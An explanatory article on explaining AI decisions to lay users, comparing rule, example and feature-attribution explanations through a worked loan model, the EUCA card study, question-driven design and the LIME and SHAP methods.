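# Explaining AI decisions to lay users with rules, examples and salient features

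## The three forms of explanation and what they are meant to achieve

Explaining an AI decision means telling a person why an AI system produced a particular output, such as why a bank's software refused a loan or why a diagnostic program suggested flu. The research field that develops such explanations is called explainable AI. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) criticised the field for working mainly for engineers, who want to find faults in their own systems, and largely ignoring everyone else, including lay users. A lay user is someone who uses an AI system, or is affected by its decisions, and has no training in machine learning. A doctor or a judge can be a lay user. Lay users also have a wider range of goals than engineers. A house seller may look at a predicted price to learn how to raise it, while an estate agent may want to know why the prediction differs from her own.

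The model is the part of an AI system that turns an input into an output. Its input consists of features, which are single pieces of information such as an income, a word in an email or a region of an image. A person can read off how the features determine the output in a small model, but nobody can do this for a large neural network, so someone has to construct the explanation separately.

Jin and colleagues reviewed existing techniques for explaining AI decisions and kept those whose results people can understand without technical knowledge. Nearly all of these present their reasons in one of three forms: rules, examples or features. The rest give background information, such as the data behind the model and how often it is right.

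### One loan, three explanations

An invented loan model, small enough to check by hand, shows how the forms differ. It computes a score from three features, with money in thousands of dollars:

score = income − 2 × debt + 2 × years in the job

The model approves a loan when the score is 30 or more. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and one year in the job. Her score is 40 − 20 + 2 = 22, so the model refuses her. The refusal can come with any of these explanations:

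- Rule: if income is 40 or less, debt is 10 or more and time in the job is under five years, the model refuses.
- Example: another applicant, with an income of 42, a debt of 11 and two years in the job, also got a refusal.
- Features: income added 40 points, debt took away 20 and time in the job added 2.

All three explanations are true of the model, but they give different information. A rule explanation is an if-then statement, or a set or tree of them, describing when the model gives a particular output. The rule here has no exceptions, because nobody who meets its conditions can reach 30, but it doesn't help anyone with an income of 41.

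An example explanation shows one or more cases and their outcomes alongside the case being explained. Jin and colleagues also count counterfactuals as examples. These are changed versions of the case for which the model would give a different output. For instance, the same applicant with a debt of 6 would score exactly 30 and get her loan.

The third form uses feature attribution, a number or highlight that shows how much each feature raised or lowered a single output. The points above are measured from zero, and a different starting point would give different numbers.

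The feature sentence is a local explanation because it concerns one output. The formula is global because it covers the model's whole behaviour. The rule is somewhere between them, since one applicant's case prompted it but it holds for everybody who meets its conditions.

Real models are seldom simple enough to read directly, so builders often fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the complex one and that people can read. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model does. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, accepted that only a complete description of a model can be completely faithful to it. They used a surrogate that matches the model for inputs close to the case being explained, and they balanced faithfulness against simplicity because a list of hundreds of weighted features would be hard to understand.

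Suppose someone explains the loan model with the surrogate "approve when income minus twice the debt is at least 28". This rule matches the model's decision for every applicant with one year in the job. But for an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 15 and ten years in the job, the model gives a score of 30 and approves the loan. The surrogate gives 10 and predicts a refusal. A lay reader can't tell from the rule which applicants it works for.

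The three forms developed separately. Rule explanations go back to expert systems, programs that reasoned with if-then rules taken from human specialists. By 1973, MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, could display in English the rule behind any question it asked. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN team's own history, traces this feature to a debugging command, later replaced by WHY and HOW commands for moving up and down the chain of reasoning. Example explanations came from case-based reasoning, in which a program handles a new problem by retrieving similar old ones. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) dates the first true pairings of a neural network with retrieved cases that explain its outputs to 1999, and calls user evaluation a "much-ignored issue" in that work. Feature attribution for complex models mostly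 dates from the mid-2010s onward. LIME, a method introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, can be applied to any classifier because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

### Explanation as a scaffold

MYCIN also showed early on that an accurate explanation may teach little. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) describes reusing the program's rules to tutor medical students and being surprised by how little its explanation facility helped them. For example, one rule forbids prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight but omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A student can memorize this rule without knowing when an exception might make sense. Clancey found that, across the rule base, the specialists' reasons for linking a condition to a conclusion had never been put into the program.

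In education research, help that does leave the learner more capable is called scaffolding: temporary support that lets a learner do a task and is withdrawn as skill grows. *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) uses the term for the help a tutor gave children aged three to five in building a wooden pyramid that was too hard for them alone. *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004) treats the withdrawal of support as part of the definition, and adds that a good tutor keeps judging what the learner can already do and adjusts the help to fit.

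In his 2002 keynote lecture *The Why?*, David Wood gives the example of two six-year-olds who had to decide whether they had enough money for an 18-pence eraser. The boy counted a ten-pence coin as one. The girl picked it up, said "ten", counted on slowly through the pennies and then left him to try. The next day, he could do a variety of such tasks on his own.

Wood lists what a tutor does in such an exchange, including drawing attention to what the learner has overlooked, reducing the number of choices and modelling the task. AI explanations can do some of this. A feature list directs the user's attention, and a short rule narrows down what the user has to think about. The comparison with tutoring also requires that the user end up able to anticipate the system without the explanation.

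The loan model shows how demanding this is. A new applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 12 and four years in the job. The model scores her at 34 and approves her. A user who has seen only the rule cannot predict this, because an income of 50 falls outside its conditions. The refused neighbour is too different from her to help. The feature sentence is more useful, at least to a reader who is good with numbers and can work out that each thousand of income adds one point, each thousand of debt subtracts two and each year in the job adds two. That reader still has to know that the threshold is 30 and assume that the points grow in proportion, which is true here but may not be in a complex model.

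Not every explanation has to meet this standard. Pea points out that people do many things with computers that they could never do without them, and that in these cases fading is "simply out of the question". He calls such arrangements distributed intelligence and does not regard them as failed teaching. A loan officer whose screen always shows an explanation may be in that position, but an applicant at home wondering whether to pay off some debt before reapplying has to reason without one.

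Good help does not by itself build skill. In *Althea* (2026), a study of AI assistance with fact-checking, people judged claims more accurately while they had the system but lost that advantage when they returned without it. Participants who had gone through the evidence with the system before getting its verdict kept the habit of looking at evidence, but they lost the accuracy advantage too. It is therefore risky to infer learning from good performance with an explanation on the screen, whether or not the designer plans to withdraw the support gradually.

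### Worked examples and bare cases

The word "example" can mislead anyone who comes to AI explanations from teaching. In *Using Worked Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content*, Renkl (2023) describes a textbook worked example as containing a problem, the steps of its solution and the final answer. Atkinson, Derry and colleagues call it an expert's model of problem solving for the learner to study and copy. In a worked example of the loan decision, the income is 40, subtracting twice the debt leaves 20, and adding twice the years in the job gives 22. This is below 30, so the loan is refused.

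Most AI example explanations show only a case and its outcome, such as the applicant with 42, 11 and 2 who was also refused, and the user has to guess what connects the two. Guessing from resemblance easily goes wrong. If that applicant's debt were 7 instead of 11, she would look much the same, but her score would rise from 24 to 32 and the model would approve her.

Renkl's account of why worked examples suit beginners suggests that leaving the steps out of an example is a serious problem. Novices who have to solve problems straight away are often overwhelmed and fall back on tricks such as copying an earlier solution and changing the numbers. They sometimes get the right answer this way without understanding the principle. Studying the steps first avoids this, but many learners still don't connect the steps to the principle unless someone prompts them. A user given a bare case has to supply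 both the steps and the principle, which is more than teachers ask of beginners.

In the paired systems that Keane and Kenny surveyed, a neural network makes the prediction, and a separate program then uses weights extracted from the network to look up similar cases. A retrieved case, such as a similar house or patient, is evidence that the prediction is reasonable, but it was not a step in the network's calculation. Designers cannot simply add the actual steps to the explanation, because a lay person could not follow them.

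### Four aims that come apart

The MYCIN team wanted explanations for several overlapping reasons, including understanding, education, acceptance and persuasion. The field still mixes these aims. Because an explanation can achieve one aim and fail at another, it helps to separate four aims for lay users: finding the explanation clear, predicting what the system will do, deciding well with its help, and knowing what to change to get a different output.

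Clarity is the easiest to ask about and probably the least informative. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people choose the best age to start drawing a US state pension in a series of invented cases. During practice, one group got informative messages after each answer, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. A second group got empty messages, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run", and a third got none. Everyone then took a test without messages.

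The two groups with messages were equally satisfied with the program that gave them, but the informative group missed the best age by 2.52 years on average and the empty group by 3.05. The group with no messages missed it by 2.87 years. Its difference from the informative group was just short of statistical significance, though the informative group earned significantly more bonus money. The messages taught people about pensions, and a calculator determined the correct answers, so the study is better evidence about learning a task than about understanding a machine-learning model.

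People's confidence in their own reading of an explanation is also a poor guide to whether they have understood it. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested 455 people on heatmaps, which colour the regions of an image that counted most for a model's output. Average confidence was 73 per cent and average accuracy was 51 per cent. Labarta and colleagues divide understanding into perceiving an explanation, comprehending it and interpreting it as information about the model. Someone can perceive and comprehend an explanation, feel confident, and still misinterpret what it shows about the model. Researchers who want to know whether people can predict a system therefore use simulation tests, in which participants say what the model will do.

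Predicting a system's decisions is also a different skill from deciding well with its help. A loan officer may foresee every refusal the model makes and still not notice which ones are mistakes. A persuasive explanation can increase over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated how well various explanations helped them understand how a language model had reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to explanations produced afterwards and independently of the model's reasoning, and the lowest to the model's own reasoning traces, which were rated helpful in 56.5 per cent of responses. Explanations that were better at convincing people that an answer was correct also made them worse at spotting wrong answers.

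Knowing what to change is a separate matter, and lay users tend to infer it from explanations that do not provide it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine people three explanations of a credit applicant's score, one at a time: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score changes as one feature varies. For each explanation, participants had to say which features counted most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt, whether raising it would raise the score, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation contained enough information to answer all four questions.

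Participants rarely noticed this, and they filled the gaps with assumptions about how the explanation worked. Seven of the nine thought the features that changed in the counterfactual were the most important ones for the original score. Four used the attributions to decide whether a feature should go up or down, and one of them reasoned that features with negative contributions must have low values and so needed to go up. In the loan model, debt is the feature with a negative contribution, so an applicant who reasoned the same way would borrow more and lose two points for every extra thousand.

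## Finding out what users need and which form they choose

Anyone who explains the loan model has to decide which questions to answer. Builders' own guesses are a poor guide because the field focuses on engineers, which *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) calls "expert-centric bias". Instead, builders can collect users' questions about the system, or show users mock-up explanations and see which ones they pick. They can do both before writing any explanation software.

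### Collecting questions

Lim and Dey (2009) collected questions about context-aware applications, programs that react to what they sense about a person's situation. They first used scenarios of four real applications to find out what people wanted to know and in which circumstances. In a second experiment, they tested which kinds of information people would ask for and whether getting it would satisfy them. The resulting question types include why, why not, how, what if and what else, along with questions about input, output, certainty and control.

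Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, adapted these types to machine learning. They listed the explanation methods then available, worked out which questions each could answer, and arrived at nine categories. Sample questions in each category make up their question bank. For the loan model, the categories might contain:

- Input: which past loans did the bank use to build the model?
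- Output: what does a refusal mean for my application?
- Performance: how often is the model wrong?
- How: what does it look at in general?
- Why: why did it refuse me?
- Why not: why didn't it approve me, as it did my neighbour?
- What if: what if I stayed in my job another year? (The score would be 24, still a refusal.)
- How to be that: what would get me an approval? (A debt of 6 instead of 10.)
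- How to still be this: how much more could I borrow and keep my approval? (An applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 12 and four years in the job could go up to a debt of 14.)

Some of these questions are easy to confuse. A user asking "what if" wants to know what outcome a given change would produce, while one asking "how to be that" wants to know what change would produce a given outcome. People who ask why have often been surprised and want to know why the outcome they expected didn't happen. One designer complained that she could learn from LIME that a garment wouldn't sell because it was boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have sold.

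She was one of 20 design practitioners at IBM whom Liao and colleagues interviewed about the questions their products' users ask. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and 124 of them fitted the nine categories. Most of the others were too specific to one product or were about things such as how the system changes over time and what results other people had got. The designers ranked "why" and "why not" near the top and performance at the bottom, partly because they thought accuracy figures meant little to lay users. They recalled only three questions about changing the input or the outcome.

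These are designers' impressions of users, and users may differ. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the bank into a procedure that starts with the users themselves:

1. Agree with users on what the AI will do, then ask what they would want to understand about it. For every question, ask why they would ask it and what a good answer would look like.
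2. Group similar questions and decide which groups matter most, for instance by counting. Group the reasons separately.
3. Look up candidate explanation methods for the most important groups in a table, with an engineer who knows the model.
4. Draft a design, compare it with the reasons from the second step, and revise it, preferably with users.

They followed these steps with a team building a system to predict which patients risked an unplanned stay in hospital. Nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions, between three and twelve each. All nine asked why a patient was at risk. Six asked how to lower the risk, five asked about the training data and four asked about performance. The performance questions were about where the model might fail, such as which patients it worked less well for, and nobody mentioned a standard accuracy measure. Questions about changing the outcome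 were common here, although IBM's designers had hardly noticed any. The products differed, so the comparison is rough, but it is a good reason not to rely on designers' accounts of what users want to know.

The follow-up about reasons was also useful, because people asked the same "why" question for different purposes. They wanted to understand a patient, choose a next step, decide whether a patient needed more of their time, or judge whether the prediction was reliable. The team's first answer to "how to be that" listed the factors whose removal would lower the predicted risk most, including past emergency visits and mood disorders. This draft failed the requirement that explanations should suggest practical next steps, since nobody can undo an emergency visit. The engineers then stopped the system from suggesting features that can't be changed, and the designers linked other features to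 something a doctor could do. For example, "pneumonia risk" now led to a page for ordering a vaccine.

A team that can't reach many users can use the question bank's 50 questions as a checklist, but it will miss any question not on the list. Open questioning is also limited, because someone who has never seen an explanation of an AI decision may not know what to ask for. Participants who knew more about AI asked more questions and covered more topics; the one who asked twelve had worked with AI systems extensively.

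### Putting the forms on cards

The End-User-Centered Explainable AI framework (EUCA), by Jin and colleagues, deals with this by showing people the options. It divides rules, examples and features into eight more specific forms, all of which existing software can produce. Four of them are familiar from the loan applicant's refusal: feature attribution, the similar example, the counterfactual example and the decision rule. A builder could put the other four on cards for her as well:

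- Feature shape: a curve of the output against one feature. For debt it is a straight line that falls two points for every extra thousand.
- Feature interaction: a coloured map of how two features act together. The loan score has no interactions, because each feature adds or subtracts its points whatever the others are.
- Typical example: an applicant who is representative of those the model refuses.
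- Decision tree: a diagram of branching conditions that leads to an approval or a refusal.

The example forms differ in whether they resemble the applicant and whether they share her outcome. A similar example resembles her but may have any outcome. A typical example has the same outcome but need not resemble her. A counterfactual resembles her but has a different outcome.

Four more cards carry supplementary information: the input, the output with its degree of certainty, the model's performance, and the dataset behind it.

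The designer can make the cards without a working model. They pick a few features that people will recognize, such as the size and age of a house, and fill in a template for each form of explanation with invented values. Preparing several versions of a card helps, for example one in words and one as a chart.

The designer then needs to know what people want an explanation for. Jin and colleagues call these purposes explanation goals and took eleven of them from earlier research. Some concern checking the AI: deciding how far to trust it, making sure it is safe, detecting bias, and dealing with expected and unexpected predictions. Others involve using what the AI offers to learn, tell similar cases apart, improve one's own predicted outcome, discuss a decision with others, write a report, or weigh competing aims.

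In a session, the designer describes a situation and one goal, and the user selects the cards that would help, then ranks and combines them. Users can alter a card or sketch a new one. They explain their choices and say whether the combination would meet the goal. The designer uses the results of several sessions to make a rough paper prototype, shows it to users, and only then looks for algorithms to produce the chosen forms.

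### What 32 people chose

Jin and colleagues tried this in 2019 with 32 adults from the Vancouver area, aged 19 to 73, with no training in AI or data science. The study used four stories, in which the participant gets an AI system's price estimate for a house they are selling, gets a program's prediction of their diabetes risk, considers buying a self-driving car, or revises for a biology exam with a bird recognition tool. Sessions averaged a little over an hour.

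Before seeing any cards, participants said what they would want to know for each goal. Many had little interest in an explanation if a prediction matched their expectations. If it didn't, most wanted reasons, and many asked for a list of the key features, though a few would have trusted their own judgement or asked a human expert. Participants also asked for things that no explanation form provides, such as approval from a health authority, the company's reputation or a test drive.

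The researcher then went through the cards, answered questions and checked that participants understood them. Participants selected and ranked the cards next, producing 248 sets of choices. In *Invisible Users*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the study and broke the choices down by goal. Feature attribution appeared in the most sets (143), followed by similar examples (110), decision trees (105), rules (98), typical examples (94), counterfactuals (82), feature shape (57) and feature interaction (39). However, the car and bird stories used images and had no cards for feature shape or feature interaction.

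Participants chose feature attribution most often, but they usually combined several cards. Sets averaged between four and five cards, including the supplementary ones. In 231 of 279 responses, participants said that their combination would meet the goal.

The preferred form also changed with the goal. For improving their own outcome, participants chose counterfactuals 18 times out of 22 and attributions 11 times. They included rules in 12 of 14 sets for telling similar birds apart, for learning and for writing a report. For deciding whether to trust the AI, they included the performance and output cards in 20 of 38 sets each, slightly ahead of attributions with 17. IBM's designers had thought performance would matter least to lay users.

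### What people liked, misread and wanted

All the participants immediately understood that a feature attribution shows which features counted most, and they liked comparing it with their own view of what should count. But when they used it to decide what to do, some took the attributions for causes or assumed that each feature worked independently of the others. One woman saw that body weight counted for more than exercise in her predicted diabetes risk and concluded that she should change her diet "instead of like responding by going to the gym everyday". The card didn't justify this, because a model can use a feature that is only correlated with diabetes, and even a feature that causes it may be hard to change.

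The same reading would mislead the loan applicant, although her attribution is exact. Income has the largest number, so she might try to earn 8 thousand more, even though paying off 4 thousand of debt would add the same eight points. Participants still included attributions in half of their sets for improving an outcome, the goal for which this mistake does the most harm. Jin and colleagues suggest warning users that changing an important feature may not change the real-world outcome. Participants asked for less detail, such as a plain ranking with the numbers available on request.

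Feature shape suited questions about change better, because people could read off how much a change would achieve. One participant noted that more exercise would hardly help where the exercise curve was flat. People wanted their own position marked on the curve. One also saw that a curve relating price to house size is misleading if it ignores the age of the house, and proposed drawing it for houses that were otherwise like his own. Almost no one could make sense of feature interaction maps.

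Participants found similar examples natural, and the examples could be persuasive in a way that numbers were not. A participant who read about someone her own age with diabetes said that the accuracy figures had spoken to her brain, but this "kind of got me in the gut". This calls for caution, because one similar case is little evidence of how good the model is. Jin and colleagues report that participants also compared the cases and made up their own explanations of the model's reasoning. They became confused when similar cases had different outcomes, and wanted a table that set the cases side by side and highlighted the differences.

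Typical examples mostly failed. Only seven participants clearly understood that such a case stands for a whole group, and most treated it as another similar example. The framework defines a typical example as the case with the highest probability of the output, which may add to the confusion. If a model's probability of refusal rises as the score falls, that case would be the applicant deepest in debt, who is hardly typical. Several participants would have preferred unusual cases, such as the car driving at night or a dog running into the road.

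Opinions of counterfactuals depended on the scenario. For the house and diabetes predictions, participants saw them as the most direct advice on what to do. But one participant preparing for the bird exam feared that pictures of two nearly identical birds would make him remember the wrong one. Some couldn't see how a counterfactual differed from an attribution, because both cards highlighted features. Participants most often wanted counterfactuals to suggest changes within their control, and one house seller wanted suggestions within his budget.

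People found rules precise and similar to the way humans explain things, as long as they were short. But one participant complained that the short bird rule "could apply to so many other birds". Others thought the rules were instructions that people had given the AI, when the system had in fact learned from data. This misunderstanding is serious because anyone who believes that a human wrote the refusal rule will think that a human considered it reasonable, and may complain to the wrong person. Decision trees contain much the same information, but seven participants had difficulty reading them, even though the tree on the card had only two features. With both forms, people looked for the part that applied to their own case and wanted the rest hidden or greyed out.

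Of the four supplementary cards, the dataset card was the hardest to understand, and some participants mistook its graph of the training data for a feature shape. Nearly everyone understood an accuracy rate, but many had trouble with a margin of error on a house price.

### How far the choices can guide a builder

These findings come from cards with tidy, invented content. A real model might produce an attribution with forty features, a "similar" house that isn't very similar, or a rule with nine conditions, and people who liked the cards might not like those explanations. The study also had no working model, so it couldn't test whether participants understood one. It recorded their preferences and comments, and people do not always perform best with the explanations they prefer.

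The counts by goal also depend on the stories used. Telling similar cases apart, learning from the AI and writing a report occurred only in the bird story, where the exam required a short written statement. Rules were among the few cards that already consisted of text, so their 12 out of 14 may reflect the exam more than the goal, and is weak evidence that rules are the best form for learning in general. Safety came up only in the car story, with ten sets of choices. A few participants also picked a card because of the particular features shown on it. Jin and colleagues warn against choosing a form from these counts without making prototypes.

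The misreadings deserve more weight than the preferences because they occurred even after a researcher had explained the cards in person and invited questions. An applicant who opens a refusal letter at home gets no such help. It is less certain how common the misreadings are, since there is no count for most of them. The study also predates ChatGPT by three years, and only six participants used AI at work or in daily life, so people today may have different expectations.

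### Asking or showing

Jin and colleagues object to frameworks that lead straight from a user's question to an explanation method. They argue that users get no say until the designers have settled on a solution, which by then is hard to abandon. They also point out that nobody had shown that the recommended methods answer the questions. This second objection applies to the question-bank paper's table, which four further experts reviewed but no users tried.

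The first is less convincing for the hospital project. Liao and colleagues revised their design as a prototype and took it back to the same doctors and nurses. They also compared their list of risk factors with what people had said in the interviews, and found that the list was useless before any user had seen it.

Each approach finds problems that the other misses. People read a bar chart of attributions as a list of causes, but no list of questions would have revealed this, because the mistake appears only when they have the chart in front of them. Cards direct attention to what is on them, and the EUCA participants asked for official approval and a test drive before they had seen any. A builder with time for both should therefore ask questions first and show the cards afterwards. It would be wise to replace the cards' invented content with real output as soon as the model can produce some,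 and to ask people to explain each card in their own words before they rank it.

Jin and colleagues describe three algorithms that designers have since based on the participants' wishes. One looks for rare cases in which the AI's mistakes would be serious, one produces a decision tree with collapsible branches, and one lets users choose which features a counterfactual may change. The team also used EUCA to design prototypes with 25 doctors. This work is evidence that the participants' comments are specific enough to guide design, but it doesn't show that people understand the resulting explanations better.

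*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) is a form for recording which types of question a system can answer, and whether it generates the answers itself or a person has to write them. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (2025) compares interviews, focus groups and surveys as ways to collect users' needs, and *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026) collects them using tables that describe how people will use a system. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) offers a guideline and a workflow for explainability requirements.

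### From goal to candidate form

The table lists the cards a builder might try first for each goal. The counts, from the reanalysis by Jin and colleagues, show how many sets of choices included each card.

| User's goal | Candidate forms | Sets that included them | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide how far to trust the AI | Performance; output with certainty; feature attribution | 20, 20 and 17 of 38 | Margins of error are hard to read |
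| Resolve a disagreement with the AI | Feature attribution; similar example | 28 and 25 of 46 | Similar cases with mixed outcomes confuse people |
| Confirm an expected output | Feature attribution; similar example | 13 and 12 of 21 | Some users want no explanation |
| Improve one's own outcome | Counterfactual; feature shape | 18 and 13 of 22 | Include only changes the user can make |
| Detect bias | Feature attribution; performance | 12 and 12 of 20 | People want results for their own group |
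| Make sure the AI is safe | Feature attribution; similar example | 9 and 7 of 10 | Car story only; people also want extreme cases |
| Tell similar cases apart | Rule; counterfactual | 12 and 10 of 14 | Bird story only |
| Learn from the AI | Rule; decision tree drawn as a flow chart | 12 and 10 of 14 | Bird story only; short rules can be too broad |
| Discuss the decision with others | Feature attribution; output | 27 and 21 of 38 | Listeners first need a reason to trust the AI |
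| Write a report | Rule | 12 of 14 | Bird story only; the exam required written text |
| Weigh competing aims | Feature attribution; input; performance | 8, 7 and 7 of 11 | Users want to be able to overrule the AI |

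## Explaining with the features that counted most

Feature attribution, the EUCA participants' most frequent choice, is easy to produce for the loan model because its formula is short. For a large neural network, the builder has to work out each feature's contribution by changing the input and recording how the output changes. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for this. LIME estimates how strongly the output responds to each feature among cases similar to the one in question. SHAP divides the difference between this case's output and a reference output among the features.

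### LIME: a short formula for one neighbourhood

Applied to the refused applicant, with her income of 40, debt of 10 and one year in the job, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues goes like this:

1. Make many altered copies of her application, such as (41, 10, 1), (40, 8, 1) and (45, 9, 3).
2. Run the model on every copy. These three score 23, 26 and 33.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real application: weight = exp(−distance² ÷ width²). A copy one width away gets a weight of 0.37, and a copy two widths away only 0.02.
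4. Pick a few features and find the linear formula in them that best fits the scores, with errors on the heavily weighted copies costing the most.

For text, the copies leave out some of the words. For images, they grey out patches of similar pixels. The builder sets the maximum number of features in the formula.

The loan score is a linear formula, so a fit with all three features recovers its weights of 1, −2 and 2 exactly. For other models, the fitted weights depend on the width and on the range of the copies. Suppose the builder fits the formula to the loan model's decisions (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) instead of its scores, and varies her income by at most 2 and the other two features by at most 1. The best of these copies, with values of 42, 9 and 2, scores 28. The model refuses every copy, so the fitted weights are all zero and no feature appears to have counted. Varying the copies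 more fixes this, but the formula then describes people less like her.

The copies are also random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates that this sampling alone makes LIME's explanations uncertain. A builder can check by running the method several times on the same case, and can use more copies if the top features keep changing. Ribeiro and colleagues also propose measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing that figure to the user. In their own tests on models that used at most ten features for any case, LIME found over 90 per cent of those features. But a model that curves sharply even among similar cases may have no faithful linear explanation.

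### SHAP: dividing up a difference

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which compares the applicant with a baseline. Here the baseline is an average applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 8 and five years in the job, whom the model scores at 44. When the refused applicant's figures replace these one at a time, her income lowers the score to 34, her debt lowers it to 30 and her single year in the job lowers it to 22. The contributions are therefore −10, −4 and −8, which add up to the whole gap of 22 points. For a linear model, each contribution can be calculated directly by multiplying the feature's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. For debt, this is −2 × (10 − 8) = −4.

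The order of the swaps makes no difference here, but it does when features interact. Suppose the bank takes a further 6 points off anyone with both a debt of 10 or more and less than two years in the job. The refused applicant now scores 16, while the average applicant still scores 44. Swapping in her debt lowers the score by 4 points if it is done before swapping in her time in the job, but by 10 if it is done afterwards, because the penalty then applies.

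Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players settles this by averaging over all possible orders. As a formula:

contribution of feature i = sum over all S of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

n is the number of features, S is each set of features other than i, including the empty set, and s is the number of features in S. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For debt, the four sets give ⅓ × (−4) with nothing before it, ⅙ × (−4) after income, ⅙ × (−10) after time in the job and ⅓ × (−10) after both, which adds up to −7. Time in the job gets −11 and income gets −10. The three values add up to −28, the change from 44 to 16.

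Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the contributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must contribute nothing, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds more. They also showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if its closeness weighting, which they describe as a heuristic, is replaced with a particular weighting that favours copies with almost all or almost none of the features present. This makes SHAP practical, because an exact calculation needs every possible set of features, and there are eight sets for three features and over a million for twenty.

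The proof doesn't make the numbers easy to use. An applicant who reads that debt lowered her score by 7 points and time in the job by 11 cannot tell that the combination carries a penalty, or how to escape it. She would gain 8 points by either paying off one thousand of her debt or staying in her job for another year. A builder can detect such interactions by changing two features separately and then together, and comparing the effects. The explanation can then give the interaction its own line, such as "debt and short time in the job together: −6". Words are probably safer than a chart, because few EUCA participants could read the interaction maps.

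### Compared with whom?

In the original loan model, which has no penalty, the same refusal has very different attributions depending on the reference:

| Compared with | Reference score | Income | Debt | Years in the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | 0 | +40 | −20 | +2 |
| Average applicant (50, 8, 5) | 44 | −10 | −4 | −8 |
| Typical approved applicant (55, 6, 4) | 51 | −15 | −8 | −6 |

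Each row adds up to her score of 22, and none contains an error. Compared with the average applicant, her short time in the job lowered her score twice as much as her debt did. Compared with a typical approved applicant, her debt lowered it more than her time in the job. Her income appears to help when measured from zero, but it lowers her score the most in the other two rows. An explanation that leaves out the comparison is therefore incomplete, even when the arithmetic is correct. Including it takes only a few more words, as in "Compared with the average applicant, your time in the job lowered your score by 8."

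Sarpong and Commey (2026) reviewed 105 works in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. Besides the reference, the builder has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. One option is to fill in values from randomly chosen applicants, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the job. Another is to use only applicants who match the known features. If people with little time in their jobs also tend to earn less, part of the effect of low income is then attributed to time in the job. The two options agree only when the features are independent of one another. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that studies at least state such choices.

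*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, each with its own treatment of absent features, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 analysts. Analysts found some versions much clearer than others, even though the screen layout stayed the same. A version that filled in each absent feature independently with values from the data did best, and the version measured from zero did worst, with about 0.57 times the average odds of a "clear" rating. Analysts also tended to find attributions confusing when the reference cases had a particular output, which is the closest match to the row for approved applicants. However, the study was blinded, so it doesn't show how people would react to a comparison that the explanation spells out. Approved applicants are still the relevant comparison when an applicant asks why others got a loan and she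 didn't.

### Length and layout

A short list is easier to read, but its numbers no longer add up to the total. If the applicant sees only income (−10) and years in the job (−8), 4 of her 22 lost points are missing. A line for "everything else: −4" would account for them. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest adapting the number of features to what the user can handle, and used six or ten words in their experiments with people. Showing even fewer features may not help. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, explanations that concentrated on fewer features did not make the analysts more confident.

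Bars show both the size and the direction of each contribution. Highlights show words or image regions in context, but people find it hard to compare shades of colour precisely. Readers don't need to understand charts to follow sentences, and software can write these from SHAP values. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, state the output, list the features that supported it in order of importance, describe each number as above or below average, and finish with any features that opposed it. For the applicant, this gives: "The model refuses this loan because the income of 40 is below average, the one year in the job is below average and the debt of 10 is above average." The sentence is easy to follow, but a reader can't tell that income counted two and a half times as much as debt.

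Such lists can be very useful to people without training. In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, a text classifier sorted messages as Christian or atheist with 94 per cent accuracy on its own test data, but only 57 per cent on new web pages. It had learned to rely on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. Online workers who knew nothing about machine learning looked at LIME's top words and crossed out those unrelated to religion. After three rounds, each taking under four minutes, the retrained classifiers did much better on the new pages.

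### Do people understand the features themselves?

The workers succeeded partly because they knew what the words meant. A bank's customer may not know what "revolving utilisation" is, and a patient may not recognize "GTP". Rossberg and colleagues' Feature Understandability Scale, a questionnaire, measures how well people understand each feature by asking eight or nine questions about it, including how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome.

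In a pilot reported in *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), 54 people rated the features in two datasets, one for predicting which phone customers would leave and one for predicting who smoked from medical measurements. From the ten most informative features in each dataset, the researchers chose the five that people understood best and trained models on them. They compared these with models trained on the five most informative features. Using the features people understood best lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, and in one case raised it slightly.

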